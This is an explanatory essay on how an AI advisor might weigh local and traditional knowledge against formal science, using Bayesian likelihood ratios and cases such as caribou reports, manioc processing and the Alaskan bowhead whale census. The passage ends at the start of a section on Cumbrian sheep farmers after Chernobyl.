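# How AI Advisors Should Weigh Local and Traditional Knowledge Against Formal Science

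## What local knowledge, traditional knowledge and formal science are

An AI advisor is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that people ask what to believe or do. People ask AI advisors practical questions about crops, wildlife, weather and medicine. Scientists have published findings on most of these subjects, and people who live and work in a particular place have their own knowledge of them. When these sources disagree, the advisor has to decide how much to believe each.

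A farmer might tell an AI advisor that the elders' signs point to planting now, while the seasonal forecast points to waiting. Seed sown too early can die in dry ground, and a crop sown too late may not ripen before the rains end. People do use such signs. In Tanzania, Hehe and Nyakyusa people predict rainfall from flowering and animal behaviour. Quechua and Aymara communities in the Andes look at the Pleiades star cluster before dawn in late June to anticipate when the rains will start in October or November. Both examples come from *Intangible Cultural Heritage, Diverse Knowledge Systems and Climate Change*, a white paper by Orlove, Dawson and colleagues (2022) for an international meeting on culture and climate.

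Suppose early rains come to the farmer's district in four years out of ten. With no other evidence, the advisor should put the chance of early rains at 40%. The elders' report might raise that to 60%, and the forecast might then lower it to 45%. Source weighting means the size of these shifts, or how much each source changes a reader's or a model's confidence in a claim. The farmer has in effect asked how large the shifts should be.

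### The terms

Local knowledge is what people know about a place or a practice from living and working there, whether or not the knowledge is old. For example, harvesters of salal, a forest shrub sold as greenery for flower arrangements, explain that thinning the trees lets light reach the forest floor and makes the salal grow. *The unknown known*, a review of 51 studies of forest users' knowledge, takes this example from research in which people can hold local knowledge without having a long history in an area.

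Traditional knowledge is local knowledge that people have revised and handed down over generations, often by word of mouth. Studies often abbreviate local ecological knowledge to LEK and traditional ecological knowledge to TEK, though not consistently. More than a third of the 51 forest studies did not precisely define the knowledge they examined, and some used several terms as synonyms.

Formal science consists of findings that trained researchers produce with recorded methods and publish for review. This definition doesn't specify a single scientific method because, as Orlove and colleagues point out, the textbook sequence of hypothesis and test describes only some of what scientists do, and disciplines mix many forms of reasoning.

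International assessments use a broader label, Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK). The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) defines ILK in its glossary entry *indigenous and local knowledge* as bodies of knowledge, practices and beliefs about how living beings, including people, relate to one another and to their environments, so ILK covers much more than factual claims. The Convention on Biological Diversity has narrower wording, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces in its glossary entry *traditional knowledge*. It covers knowledge, innovations and practices relevant to conserving and sustainably using biodiversity. A fever remedy with no bearing on conservation would presumably fall outside it.

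The joint label is contested. Three UN mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples have urged UN bodies to stop combining Indigenous Peoples with "local communities", and the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2024) repeated the request. This demand is about peoples and does not bear directly on whose methods of predicting rain work. But the boundary between the two groups can also be political. Orlove and colleagues, who reserve "local knowledge" for non-Indigenous communities, mention rural groups in Laos that have developed their own customs for governing land over many generations. None of these groups has political recognition as Indigenous, though such recognition would not change how accurate their knowledge is.

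### How people gather, check and pass on knowledge

Much local knowledge comes from long, repeated exposure to the same few places. In the studies that *The unknown known* covers, forest users learn through observation, work, and trial and error. One beekeeper goes into the mountains to see when native bees visit the trees and which flowers they choose. Residents in another study knew which trees king vultures preferred for roosting, and noticed that sightings dwindled and then stopped after loggers removed those trees. Orlove and colleagues report that Ndau people in Zimbabwe's Chimanimani district also use bodily evidence, predicting the weather from ailments such as asthma and back pain.

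Scientists more often follow a sampling plan and measure with instruments. Climate research, for example, relies on satellites, weather stations and models. Orlove and colleagues call this research trustworthy because the measuring infrastructure has proved robust and scientists keep re-evaluating the data. They add that a few quantitative measures are too coarse to pick up many local effects. A forecast can therefore be reliable for a region but of little use to a farmer who needs to know about one valley.

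People test local knowledge mainly by using it. A farmer who plants by a bad sign loses seed. IPBES describes Indigenous and local knowledge as validated by experiment and by direct dealings with nature. People also check one another. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, regards Indigenous knowledge as systematic, with its own methods, and wants its holders to peer review research that draws on it. How well these checks work depends on whether mistakes show up quickly and plainly. In formal science, reviewers read a description of the methods before publication and other researchers can try to repeat the work, though they do not always catch the errors. Someone on another continent can read how a scientist took a measurement but has no comparable way to inspect an elder's sixty planting seasons. The scientific claim is therefore easier to examine, but that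 does not make it true.

Scientists record their findings in journals and datasets and teach them in courses. Holders of traditional knowledge keep it in memory, songs, proverbs, rituals and habits of work, and younger people learn it from relatives, through apprenticeship or by joining in. Within a community, shamans, herbalists and midwives may each know different things about medicine, and some clans do not share what they know. Someone who reports what "the elders say" might therefore be passing on one specialist's careful judgement or a proverb that everyone repeats.

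Some local knowledge is never put into words. The IPBES glossary entry for *knowledge system* lists visual, tacit and practical forms alongside written and oral ones. *The unknown known* quotes two researchers who found that people seldom voiced what they knew except on collecting trips. An outsider who reads about local knowledge is therefore usually reading an interviewer's account of it, and these accounts vary in quality. Ten of the 51 forest studies did not properly describe their methods, and 15 did not explain how they had chosen the people they treated as knowledgeable. A mistake in such a study may come from the researcher rather than the community.

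### Observations, explanations and rules

Usher (2000), writing about environmental assessment in the North, divides traditional ecological knowledge into knowledge about the environment, knowledge about how people use it, values about it, and the knowledge system itself. Usher thinks assessors need all four but have to present and examine each differently. For an advisor responding to a single statement, a rougher sorting by kind of claim is more convenient. A hunter might make several kinds of claim at once, saying that there are fewer caribou, that the road drove them off, and that nobody should hunt there.

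"There are fewer caribou" is an observation. People can test it fairly directly against counts, harvest records or other hunters' reports, as long as everyone means the same area and years. Caribou can become scarce around a village while the herd as a whole stays the same size, and then the hunter and a biologist who has surveyed the whole range are both right.

"The road drove them off" is a causal explanation, which is harder to test. Testing it requires finding out whether the decline began when the road opened, whether caribou also left valleys without roads, and whether wolves, weather or hunting could account for the change. Both biologists and local people with excellent eyesight and long memories can be right about the decline and wrong about its cause.

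Evidence can test the factual assumptions behind a rule like "Do not hunt there", for example that hunting would slow the herd's recovery, but evidence alone can't establish whether the recovery matters more than a winter's meat or whether people owe the place respect.

Whether a practice works is a separate question from whether the explanation for it is true, so an advisor that rejects the explanation has not shown that the practice is useless. Orlove and colleagues report that traditional taboos in Ghana set days on which nobody may go to the river, so that the river spirit can rest. A study could measure whether the closed days improve the water, but not whether the spirit rests, and the closure might work for reasons unrelated to the spirit. *The unknown known* describes an Ethiopian case in which the religious beliefs that once protected large trees have gone, but people still conserve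 the trees because they benefit from them.

The farmer's elders have likewise made several claims at once. They have observed something, perhaps that certain trees flowered early. They take this to mean early rain, and they recommend planting. Many years of records could confirm or refute the link between early flowering and early rain even if nobody knew the mechanism, which might be an earlier change in the weather that causes both. A seasonal forecast typically gives probabilities for total rainfall over several months and a large area. "Wait" is somebody's advice based on that forecast, and whether the advice is good depends partly on the price of seed and how much food the household has left. An advisor that simply compares "plant" with "wait" overlooks the claims behind each recommendation.

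### Does a line divide Indigenous knowledge from science?

The definitions so far have treated local knowledge and formal science as separate things. *Dismantling the Divide Between Indigenous and Scientific Knowledge* (Agrawal, 1995) is the best-known attack on that separation. Agrawal criticized writers who, in championing Indigenous knowledge in development work, defined it as the opposite of Western science. They distinguished the two by content, method and context, and Agrawal thought all three distinctions failed.

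Content does not cleanly separate Indigenous knowledge from science, although the usual claim was that Indigenous knowledge deals with making a living and science with abstractions. The advocates' own studies described Indigenous ideas that went far beyond technical solutions, and science now touches nearly every part of daily life in the West. The categories are also too varied for each to have a single defining feature. Azande beliefs about witchcraft and the herding decisions of Raika shepherds in India both count as Indigenous knowledge, though they have little in common, while the plant classifications of the Hanunoo in the Philippines look much like scientific taxonomy.

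The advocates distinguished the two by method, calling science open to revision and Indigenous knowledge closed. Agrawal replies that philosophers from Bacon to Popper failed to find a rule that separates science from everything else. Fieldworkers had also found a full range of attitudes to new ideas among local people, from pride in the old methods to embarrassment about them. Agrawal suspects that scientists' attitudes vary just as much.

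Critics said that decades of technical development projects had failed because planners ignored local social and political conditions. If they were right, the projects' supposedly universal solutions also depended on their setting, contrary to the argument that Indigenous knowledge is tied to its context whereas science applies anywhere. The two bodies of knowledge have also been in contact since at least the fifteenth century, which makes it hard to treat them as having developed separately. Agrawal prefers to speak of "multiple domains and types of knowledges, with differing logics and epistemologies".

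This argument is persuasive against anyone who thinks the label settles how far to believe a claim, but less persuasive against a distinction of degree. Two forecasts for the same valley may differ in whether anyone recorded the failures, and that difference affects how far to believe each one, whoever made it. Agrawal himself says that all abstractions about knowledge must eventually face validation by a community of peers.

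Orlove and colleagues accept that modern science has borrowed heavily from Indigenous and local knowledge, and they call the boundary between them a heuristic. They keep it because without it scientific bodies tend to treat other people's knowledge as one more form of data, and because they see no universal criteria for judging all knowledge. The Inuit Circumpolar Council similarly warns against translating one source into the other. For advice, the worry is that an advisor that recognises only one kind of knowledge will in practice recognise the published kind, and will treat anything people check by other means as a claim without evidence. Agrawal had seen the same bias among advocates of Indigenous knowledge, who praised Indigenous practices and then asked for scientific tests before anyone used them.

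That is a good reason to keep the distinction in mind, though it is stronger for some claims than for others. People may well lack a common standard for judging claims about a river spirit. But elders and forecasters are both trying to predict when the rains will start, so both can be judged by whether the rain arrives by the date they give.

### How a language model gets its information

Agrawal also objected to the advocates' plan to store Indigenous knowledge in national and international archives. He argued that the knowledge would become outdated once it was separated from the people who used and revised it, and that the benefits would go mostly to those with access to the archives. A language model resembles such an archive in some respects, although nobody compiled it for that purpose.

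A language model is a program that predicts text. In training, a computer processes an enormous collection of books, web pages and papers and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The model's "beliefs", loosely speaking, are the claims it tends to state as true after training. Training does not produce a list of facts with a source for each. Broadly, a claim that appears often in the text influences the model more than a rare one, whether or not it is true. Oral knowledge influences the model only if someone has written it down, and people have documented some regions more than others. Of the 51 studies in *The unknown known*, 24 looked at communities in Asia and only three at communities in Europe.

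Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on example answers and ratings of its output. Fine-tuning mostly shapes behaviour, such as how the model follows instructions and when it hedges. It can also change how readily the model goes along with an official source or the person asking.

The model receives the rest of its information with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for relevant documents, perhaps a forecast bulletin and a leaflet on maize, and adds them to the model's input for use in the answer. The input also includes the user's message, and the farmer's advisor may have information about the elders' signs only because the farmer described them there.

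A knowledge conflict occurs when the documents given to a model contradict each other or what it learned in training. The farmer's query could easily involve both. The message favours planting, the bulletin favours waiting, and in training the model may have learned a usual date for the rains that fits neither.

An advisor should be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often its claims prove true. If it gives early rains a 70% chance on a hundred occasions, they should come on about seventy of them. But calibration alone is not enough. In a district where early rains come in four years out of ten, an advisor that answered "40%" every season would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone tell one year from another. To do better, it needs sources with some information about the particular year, so that it can raise or lower its forecast in the right years.

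## When a report from experience deserves belief

How much a report should change an advisor's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a hunter says that the local caribou herd has declined. The report is strong evidence if hunters rarely say this unless a herd has declined, but it is no evidence if the hunter would say it whatever the herd was doing.

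Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The prior odds apply before the report and the posterior odds after it.

Suppose the prior chance of a decline is 30%, perhaps because about three in ten herds in the region have shrunk. The odds are then 30 to 70, or 0.43. Suppose also that the hunter would report a decline with probability 0.8 if the herd had declined and 0.2 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the odds to 1.71 and the chance of a decline to about 63%. (These figures, and those in later versions of the example, are made up.) The report has roughly doubled the chance of a decline, but there is still more than one chance in three that the herd is fine. An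 advisor would be wrong either to dismiss the report as anecdotal or to announce a decline.

### Where the hunter's numbers come from

An advisor rarely knows how reliable a hunter is. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model for this situation, which *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) explains and tests in simulations. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener does not know which. If the listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the hunter is reliable, and otherwise treats the answer as a coin toss, the probability of hearing about a real decline is 0.6 plus half of 0.4, or 0.8, and the probability of hearing about a decline that never happened is half of 0.4, or 0.2. These are the same probabilities given for the hunter above. The coin toss represents the listener's ignorance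 of how the hunter's mistakes come about.

The listener in this model revises their beliefs about the herd and the hunter at the same time. Because a decline was unlikely to begin with, a report of one lowers the chance that the hunter is reliable from 60% to 47%. If four more hunters independently report the same thing, that chance rises to about 75%. According to Merdes and colleagues, experiments suggest that people do something similar in simple tasks.

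This is reasonable only if the prior is sound. If the 30% came from a poor survey, the hunter loses credibility because of somebody else's mistake, and an advisor that repeats this update after every disagreement may discard a good source. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither this model nor its main rival can determine whom to trust from testimony alone, so at some point the advisor needs an outside check.

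### Five hunters or one story

If five hunters report a decline and each formed that opinion independently, the advisor multiplies the odds by 4 five times. The combined likelihood ratio is 1,024, which raises the chance of a decline above 99%. If one hunter told the story and the other four are repeating it, the advisor has only one independent report, and the chance stays at 63%.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves that a guru's blind followers add no evidence for his claim. Once one person has asserted a claim, the weight of a second person's agreement is the probability that they would agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so the ratio is 1. A hunter who goes along with his brother 80% of the time, whether or not the brother is right, also adds nothing, because the ratio is still 1.

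Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a second hunter repeats the first one's opinion half the time without thinking, and otherwise judges for himself, as accurately as the first did. He would agree with probability 0.9 if the decline is real and 0.6 if it is not. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the chance that the decline is real from 63% to 72%. Agreement from a fully independent second hunter would raise it to 87%.

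How people came to their opinion often matters more than how many of them hold it. Goldman says a second person's agreement can add evidence if they saw the thing separately, or if they checked the first person's reasons and found no flaws. Reports from hunters who work different rivers are therefore better evidence than reports from hunters who share a camp, and pooling local estimates helps for the same reason. Scientists can also repeat one another. Five articles that cite the same survey provide only one survey's evidence, and Goldman thinks it is extremely common for experts in a field to have got their views from the same third party. A language model's training data may contain a single story thousands of times, which is why researchers test how models respond to repetition.

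Independence can even make an odd claim more believable than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose the caribou have moved to one of twenty valleys, all equally likely, and a hunter names one of them. Before the report, that valley had a 5% chance of being right. If the hunter is 60% likely to be reliable and otherwise picks a valley at random, the report raises the chance to 62%. If a second such hunter independently names the same valley, the chance rises to 98%, compared with 87% when two hunters make a plain report of decline. The difference arises because two people who are guessing seldom pick the same valley, though they often agree on a yes-or-no question.

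### A survey that finds no decline

Suppose that, after one hunter's report, biologists survey the herd and find no decline. They might walk a set route, called a line transect, count every animal they see, and compare the count with an older one. Animals hide and move about, so counts vary even when a herd is stable. Say this survey would detect a real decline 40% of the time and show a false decline 5% of the time. It would then find no decline in 60% of cases where the herd had shrunk and in 95% of cases where it had not. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or 0.63, which lowers the chance of a decline only from 63% to 52%.

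A better survey that would catch a real decline 95% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, would bring the chance down to about 8%. Either survey would have been strong evidence if it had found a decline:

| Survey | Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a decline, starting from 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40% of declines | No decline found | 0.63 | 52% |
| Catches 40% of declines | Decline found | 8 | 93% |
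| Catches 95% of declines | No decline found | 0.05 | 8% |
| Catches 95% of declines | Decline found | 19 | 97% |

How much weight scientific evidence deserves therefore depends on the question, as it does with the hunter's report. The weaker survey deserves a lot of weight when it finds a decline and very little when it doesn't, so it shouldn't get a single rating of "reliable" or "unreliable". A survey that could easily detect the loss of half a herd may be nearly useless for detecting the loss of a tenth. An advisor needs to know roughly how often a study would have found a decline of the size the hunter has in mind before weighing its result of "no significant decline" against the hunter's report.

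The calculation also assumes that the hunter and the biologists make their mistakes independently. If an early migration took the caribou out of the area, both would see few animals and make the same mistake.

### When experience teaches people something

The likelihood ratio of 4 assumed that hunting teaches people something about the size of herds. Psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about whether experience produces knowledge or only confidence. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, and Kahneman had spent decades showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agree that experience produces knowledge only if the environment contains regular cues to what is going on and people get prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

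Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. In careful interviews about particular cases, they identified the cues they had used. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An inability to explain a judgement is therefore weak evidence against it, and so is the absence of its cues from the literature.

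Confidence is a poor guide to who has this skill. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if they have little of it. Feedback can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself and made his predictions come true.

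Skill at one task also does not carry over reliably to related tasks. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

They were writing mostly about professionals, but their list of occupations in which expertise develops includes livestock judges, soil judges and grain inspectors, whose work is fairly close to farming. If the conditions carry over, local people should have good judgment about matters they deal with often, provided they soon find out when they were wrong. A herder finds out within days whether a listless animal was sick. A hunter learns the same morning whether the caribou were where the tracks pointed, and a farmer sees every wet spring which corner of the field floods.

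The same people are probably less reliable when outcomes are slow, rare or ambiguous. A herd may shrink by 2% a year while also shifting its range, and a hunter who sees fewer animals can't tell which change is responsible. Many illnesses clear up on their own, so a useless remedy for them appears to work most of the time. Causes, such as the road's effect on the caribou, are even harder to judge.

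Seasonal forecasts from natural signs are hard to judge from experience because the feedback is clear but comes only once a year. Suppose a sign is right in 60% of seasons, where guessing would be right in half. Over sixty planting seasons, an elder could expect it to succeed 36 times. Even with an exact tally, rather than a memory of the striking years, a worthless sign would have about an 8% chance of doing at least that well.

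Written records and statistics are better than memory for weak patterns of this kind. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. The rules did better mainly because they applied weak cues consistently.

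### Practices that work though nobody knows why

Sixty seasons may be too few for one elder to learn from, but traditional knowledge can draw on many lifetimes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this long process can produce practices better than anyone involved could have designed. His main example is manioc (cassava). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* includes this example with commentary.

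Bitter varieties of manioc grow well in poor soil and contain compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough cyanide would remain to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis after years of eating the roots.

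Henrich imagines a mother who decides to think for herself. She concludes that the work is meant to remove the bitterness, finds a quicker way to do it, and has more time for her children. Years later the family falls ill, and nothing obvious connects the illness to the steps she skipped. Henrich calls such a procedure causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow it cannot easily tell what each step is for. He argues that it can still arise if people tend to copy their healthier and more successful neighbours over many generations, without anyone learning why the practice helps.

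This is a good reason for an advisor to be slow to call a step pointless. But Henrich's critics Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the manioc case requires blind copying. The laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent acute poisoning, which anyone would notice. They asked Darna Dufour, who had done most of the research on Tukanoan manioc, about the last step, a two-day wait. She replied that it improves the bread's texture and gives it a sourdough taste, which people prefer. People could therefore have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on much faith in their ancestors. Mercier and Morin accept that the custom itself could have produced this preference, and suggest that a tasting by people from other cultures would help settle the question.

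Either way, the practice removes cyanide. But if people keep the step for the taste, its survival is weaker evidence that communities can find hidden benefits through tradition, and the health benefit may be partly luck.

Customs can also survive without doing any good. Selection of the kind Henrich describes removes practices that do enough damage, but it has little effect on a harmless charm or a tea that does nothing. People who copy a custom faithfully preserve its useless steps along with the vital ones. In experiments, children and adults copy a demonstrator's irrelevant actions even when they are alone or have been told not to.

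Reports from experience may be less reliable in medicine. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, built mathematical models in which useless and even harmful remedies sometimes spread more readily than effective ones. Patients who aren't cured keep using a remedy for longer, so more people see them using it and take it up. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* treats bad remedies, including bloodletting by the Western medical establishment, as an anomaly, on the grounds that inherited information is generally reliable in other areas of life.

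Customs can persist even when they are costly and ineffective. In the experiment behind *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, such practices persisted merely because they looked right to the participants. Harmful beliefs can persist too. Planer and Sterelny (2024), in *The Agential View of Misfortune*, examine the idea, common in small-scale societies, that sorcerers cause deaths and accidents. They think this belief is false and does far more harm than good, and are puzzled that it lasts.

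A custom's survival is evidence that it is useful, but the likelihood ratio depends on how often useless customs also survive. If nine in ten useful customs last for centuries and so do six in ten useless ones, the ratio is only 1.5. If only one in ten useless customs lasts that long, the ratio is 9. It is probably high for food processing, at least where mistakes make people visibly sick, and low for remedies for passing ailments. A useful custom may work for reasons unrelated to the explanation people give for it, as with the river closures in Ghana. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to hunt by reading the cracks in a heated caribou shoulder blade. Henrich suggests that this may have helped them by making their movements hard for the caribou to predict.

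### Judging the person who reports

An advisor can also misjudge a report because of who is speaking. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, holds that a hearer should match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Giving less because of prejudice is what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. Her central example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. His lawyer shows that the attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him anyway. In Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has distorted their perception of him as a speaker.

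In the hunter example, a prejudiced listener uses too low a likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, the listener puts the probability of a decline at 39% instead of 63%, and so thinks a decline unlikely when the evidence makes it likely. Fricker similarly argues that prejudice seldom leads people to reject a statement outright, but can lower their confidence below the threshold for belief, so that they miss out on knowledge.

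Fricker does not count every low estimate of a speaker's credibility as an injustice. A listener may be honestly mistaken about someone's expertise, as an advisor may be when nobody has recorded how a community's past predictions turned out. An honest mistake harms the forecast as much as an unjust one. Too much credibility also makes forecasts worse, though Fricker does not usually regard it as an injustice. Under her principle, the listener should estimate the hunter's reliability accurately, without adding a bonus because other people have been unfair to hunters.

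Goldman proposes that non-experts can judge reliability by five things: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An AI advisor is in an odd position because it may have read more of the science than any layperson but has no firsthand experience of the particular place in question.

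Arguments help when only one side can answer every objection. Goldman warns, however, that polished speakers can seem more knowledgeable than they are, and a biologist with practice in public hearings will be more polished than most hunters. Agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the people agreeing are independent. Credentials show that a person has satisfied those who already hold credentials. Elders have few formal credentials, so the lack of them is weak evidence against an elder's knowledge. A community's own view of who knows the animals best could play a similar role to credentials, provided it is based on more than age or rank.

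A source's interests can affect how strong its report is as evidence. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with company funding. If a source would say much the same thing whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. But a statement against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than a neutral one. Suppose hunters expect to lose their quota if officials believe the herd is shrinking. They might report a decline 30% of the time when it is real and only 2% of the time when it is not. A hunter's report of a decline would then have a ratio of 15, raising the chance that the herd is shrinking from 30% to about 87%.

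Goldman thinks track records may be the best test because a newcomer can check them. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a date in the next century, but anybody there on the day can look up and see who was right. Predictions about the onset of rain can be checked the same way. If elders and forecasters both write down their predictions before each season, a few dozen seasons or villages will show how often each prediction came before early rains and how often before late ones. Dividing those two frequencies gives the likelihood ratio without settling whose method is scientific. But such records seldom exist when somebody needs advice, and a single elder's would take decades to build up.

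### When an average does not fit the place

Formal science has a weakness that matches the hunter's limited view of the herd. Researchers usually report a trial's average result, but the person asking wants to know about one field. Suppose a new maize variety yields an average of half a tonne per hectare more in trials on many farms, with a standard deviation of 0.8 tonnes between farms. If the gains follow a bell curve, the variety does better on about 73% of farms and worse on the rest. More trials would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't change the share of farms that benefit.

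A farmer's own experience can then add evidence that the trials lack about how the variety does on that particular farm. Say the farmer planted a strip of the new variety last year and it did worse than the old one. One strip in one season is noisy evidence. It might come out worse 25% of the time on land where the new variety is really better, and 75% of the time on land where it is really worse, which gives a likelihood ratio of one third. The trials still matter because they supplied the starting estimate, a 73% chance that the variety suits this farm. The strip's result lowers that to about 48%. Three such seasons would lower it to about 9%, if the weather that spoiled one did not also spoil the others.

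Results from a single place can mislead in the other direction. In *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, Wilson and Dufour (2002) compared bitter and sweet varieties in ten Tukanoan gardens and one control garden, and found that the bitter varieties yielded more. They think this is most likely because bitter plants resist disease or insects better. If so, general advice to grow the less toxic sweet varieties could reduce Tukanoan families' harvests. But a farmer somewhere with fewer pests might gain little from growing bitter cassava, despite the extra scraping and washing it requires.

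Kahneman and Klein's conditions for relying on a statistical rule apply fairly well to such cases. The rule should come from a body of similar cases and include the variables that matter, and conditions should be unlikely to change. An advisor can often check the first two by asking the farmer about soil, slope, water and pests. If the trials included no fields like this one, the advisor should give less weight to the average and more to the farmer's experience from past seasons.

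## Cases where local people were right and officials were wrong

Farmers can use their own harvests to correct an average that researchers calculated from other people's land. Local people have also corrected officials on larger matters, including the size of a whale population and the fate of a lost naval expedition.

### Bowhead whales off Alaska

In June 1977 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, banned Native Alaskans from hunting bowhead whales. Its scientific committee thought 600 to 2,000 bowheads remained in the western Arctic. The committee's best estimate, 1,300, was 7 to 11% of the number before commercial whaling.

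*Introduction* (Tillman, 1980), a review of the dispute by the head of the US National Marine Mammal Laboratory, describes the evidence. Each spring, observers camped on the ice at Point Barrow and counted whales swimming north through the lead, a channel of open water in the sea ice. They saw 352 whales in 1976 and 327 in 1977. Adjusting for the hours when nobody could keep watch raised the totals to 762 and 715. The committee was also worried about the hunt. In 1977, crews landed 29 whales and struck another 82 that escaped, some of which probably died.

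The hunters said there were far more whales than that. According to *Using Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Science* (Huntington, 2000), they rejected the count's assumptions that all the migrating whales passed within sight of the camp and that the whales stopped migrating when pack ice closed the lead. Iñupiat whalers travelled over the ice when the lead was closed and crossed by boat to the pack ice when the lead was open, and they saw whales in both places. Harry Brower Sr., a senior whaling captain, told biologists that many whales were "out in the ice", where the counters could not see them.

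Tillman lists whales that swam by submerged or used leads farther offshore among those the counters might have missed, and the committee's range allowed for them. But *Observations on the Ice-Breaking and Ice Navigation Behavior of Migrating Bowhead Whales* (George, Clark and colleagues, 1989) reports that population estimates from 1977 to 1984 assumed that whales could not breathe without open water and so did not pass when the lead was closed.

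The hunters wanted a quota, which gave outsiders some reason to discount their claim. But outsiders could also test the claim, and the hunters suggested how. As the Anchorage Daily News reported in *Sharing traditional knowledge, Inupiat hunters advance whale science* (2022), they recommended listening for whales with hydrophones (underwater microphones) and looking for them from aircraft. Whalers already listened for bowheads by putting one end of a paddle in the water and an ear to the other.

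George and colleagues describe how three hydrophones along the edge of the ice let researchers locate calls and link successive ones into a whale's path. During 31 hours in May 1984, when ice covered nearly the whole lead, at least 139 whales passed and the observers saw three. Over four days the next spring, an estimated 665 passed and the observers saw 117. The whales were pushing up ice as much as 18 cm thick with their heads and breathing through the cracks. Observers who see three whales in 139 will report almost nothing whether or not the migration has stopped, so their earlier empty watches were very weak evidence that it had. The old assumption did have some basis, because in 1980 thick, unbroken ice in the Bering Strait apparently held the whales up, and they reached Barrow about a month late.

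Aerial surveys tested the other assumption, that all the whales passed close enough to the ice edge to be seen from it. *Ice-Based Census of Bowhead Whales Migrating Past Point Barrow, Alaska, 1978-1983* reports that 58% of the whales passed within 2 km of the edge and 80% within 4 km. Correcting for whales too distant to see raised the estimate from 3,674 to more than 4,200.

Accounts differ on how much the hunters' information changed the total. Craig George, a biologist who worked on the census for decades, told the Anchorage Daily News that the count rose by 40 to 50%. The local government's page on the subject, North Slope Borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, says the estimates roughly doubled, while Huntington has them going from 2,000–3,000 to 6,000–8,000. The whales were also multiplying. The later figures here come from NOAA Fisheries' *Bowhead Whale (Balaena mysticetus)*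 (2024), the US government's assessment of the stock:

| Year | Estimated bowheads | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,300 (range 600–2,000) | Counts from the ice, with an allowance for missed whales |
| 1978 | 4,765 | Counts from the ice, as scientists later corrected them |
| 1988 | 6,928 | Counts from the ice |
| 2001 | 10,545 | Counts from the ice |
| 2011 | 16,820 | Counts from the ice |
| 2019 | 14,025 | Counts from the ice |
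| 2019 | 17,175 | Aerial survey |

Between 1978 and 2011 the population grew by about 3.7% a year, enough to triple it. But growth cannot explain why the estimate jumped from 1,300 in 1977 to 4,765 a year later. The 1978 estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, but even its low end is twice the number the IWC acted on. The hunters were therefore right about the size of the population in 1977, and most of the increase since then is real.

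Scientists do not think the lower ice-based count in 2019 shows a decline, because unusual ice conditions that spring kept many whales out of view. Researchers flew another aerial survey in the summer of 2025 but had not yet published an estimate when NOAA Fisheries' *International Survey Counts Bowhead and Beluga Whales in the Beaufort Sea* (2026) appeared in February.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria after Chernobyl

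In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. The government first said there was no danger. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in north Wales and in parts of Cumbria, in northwest England. It said the ban would last three weeks.

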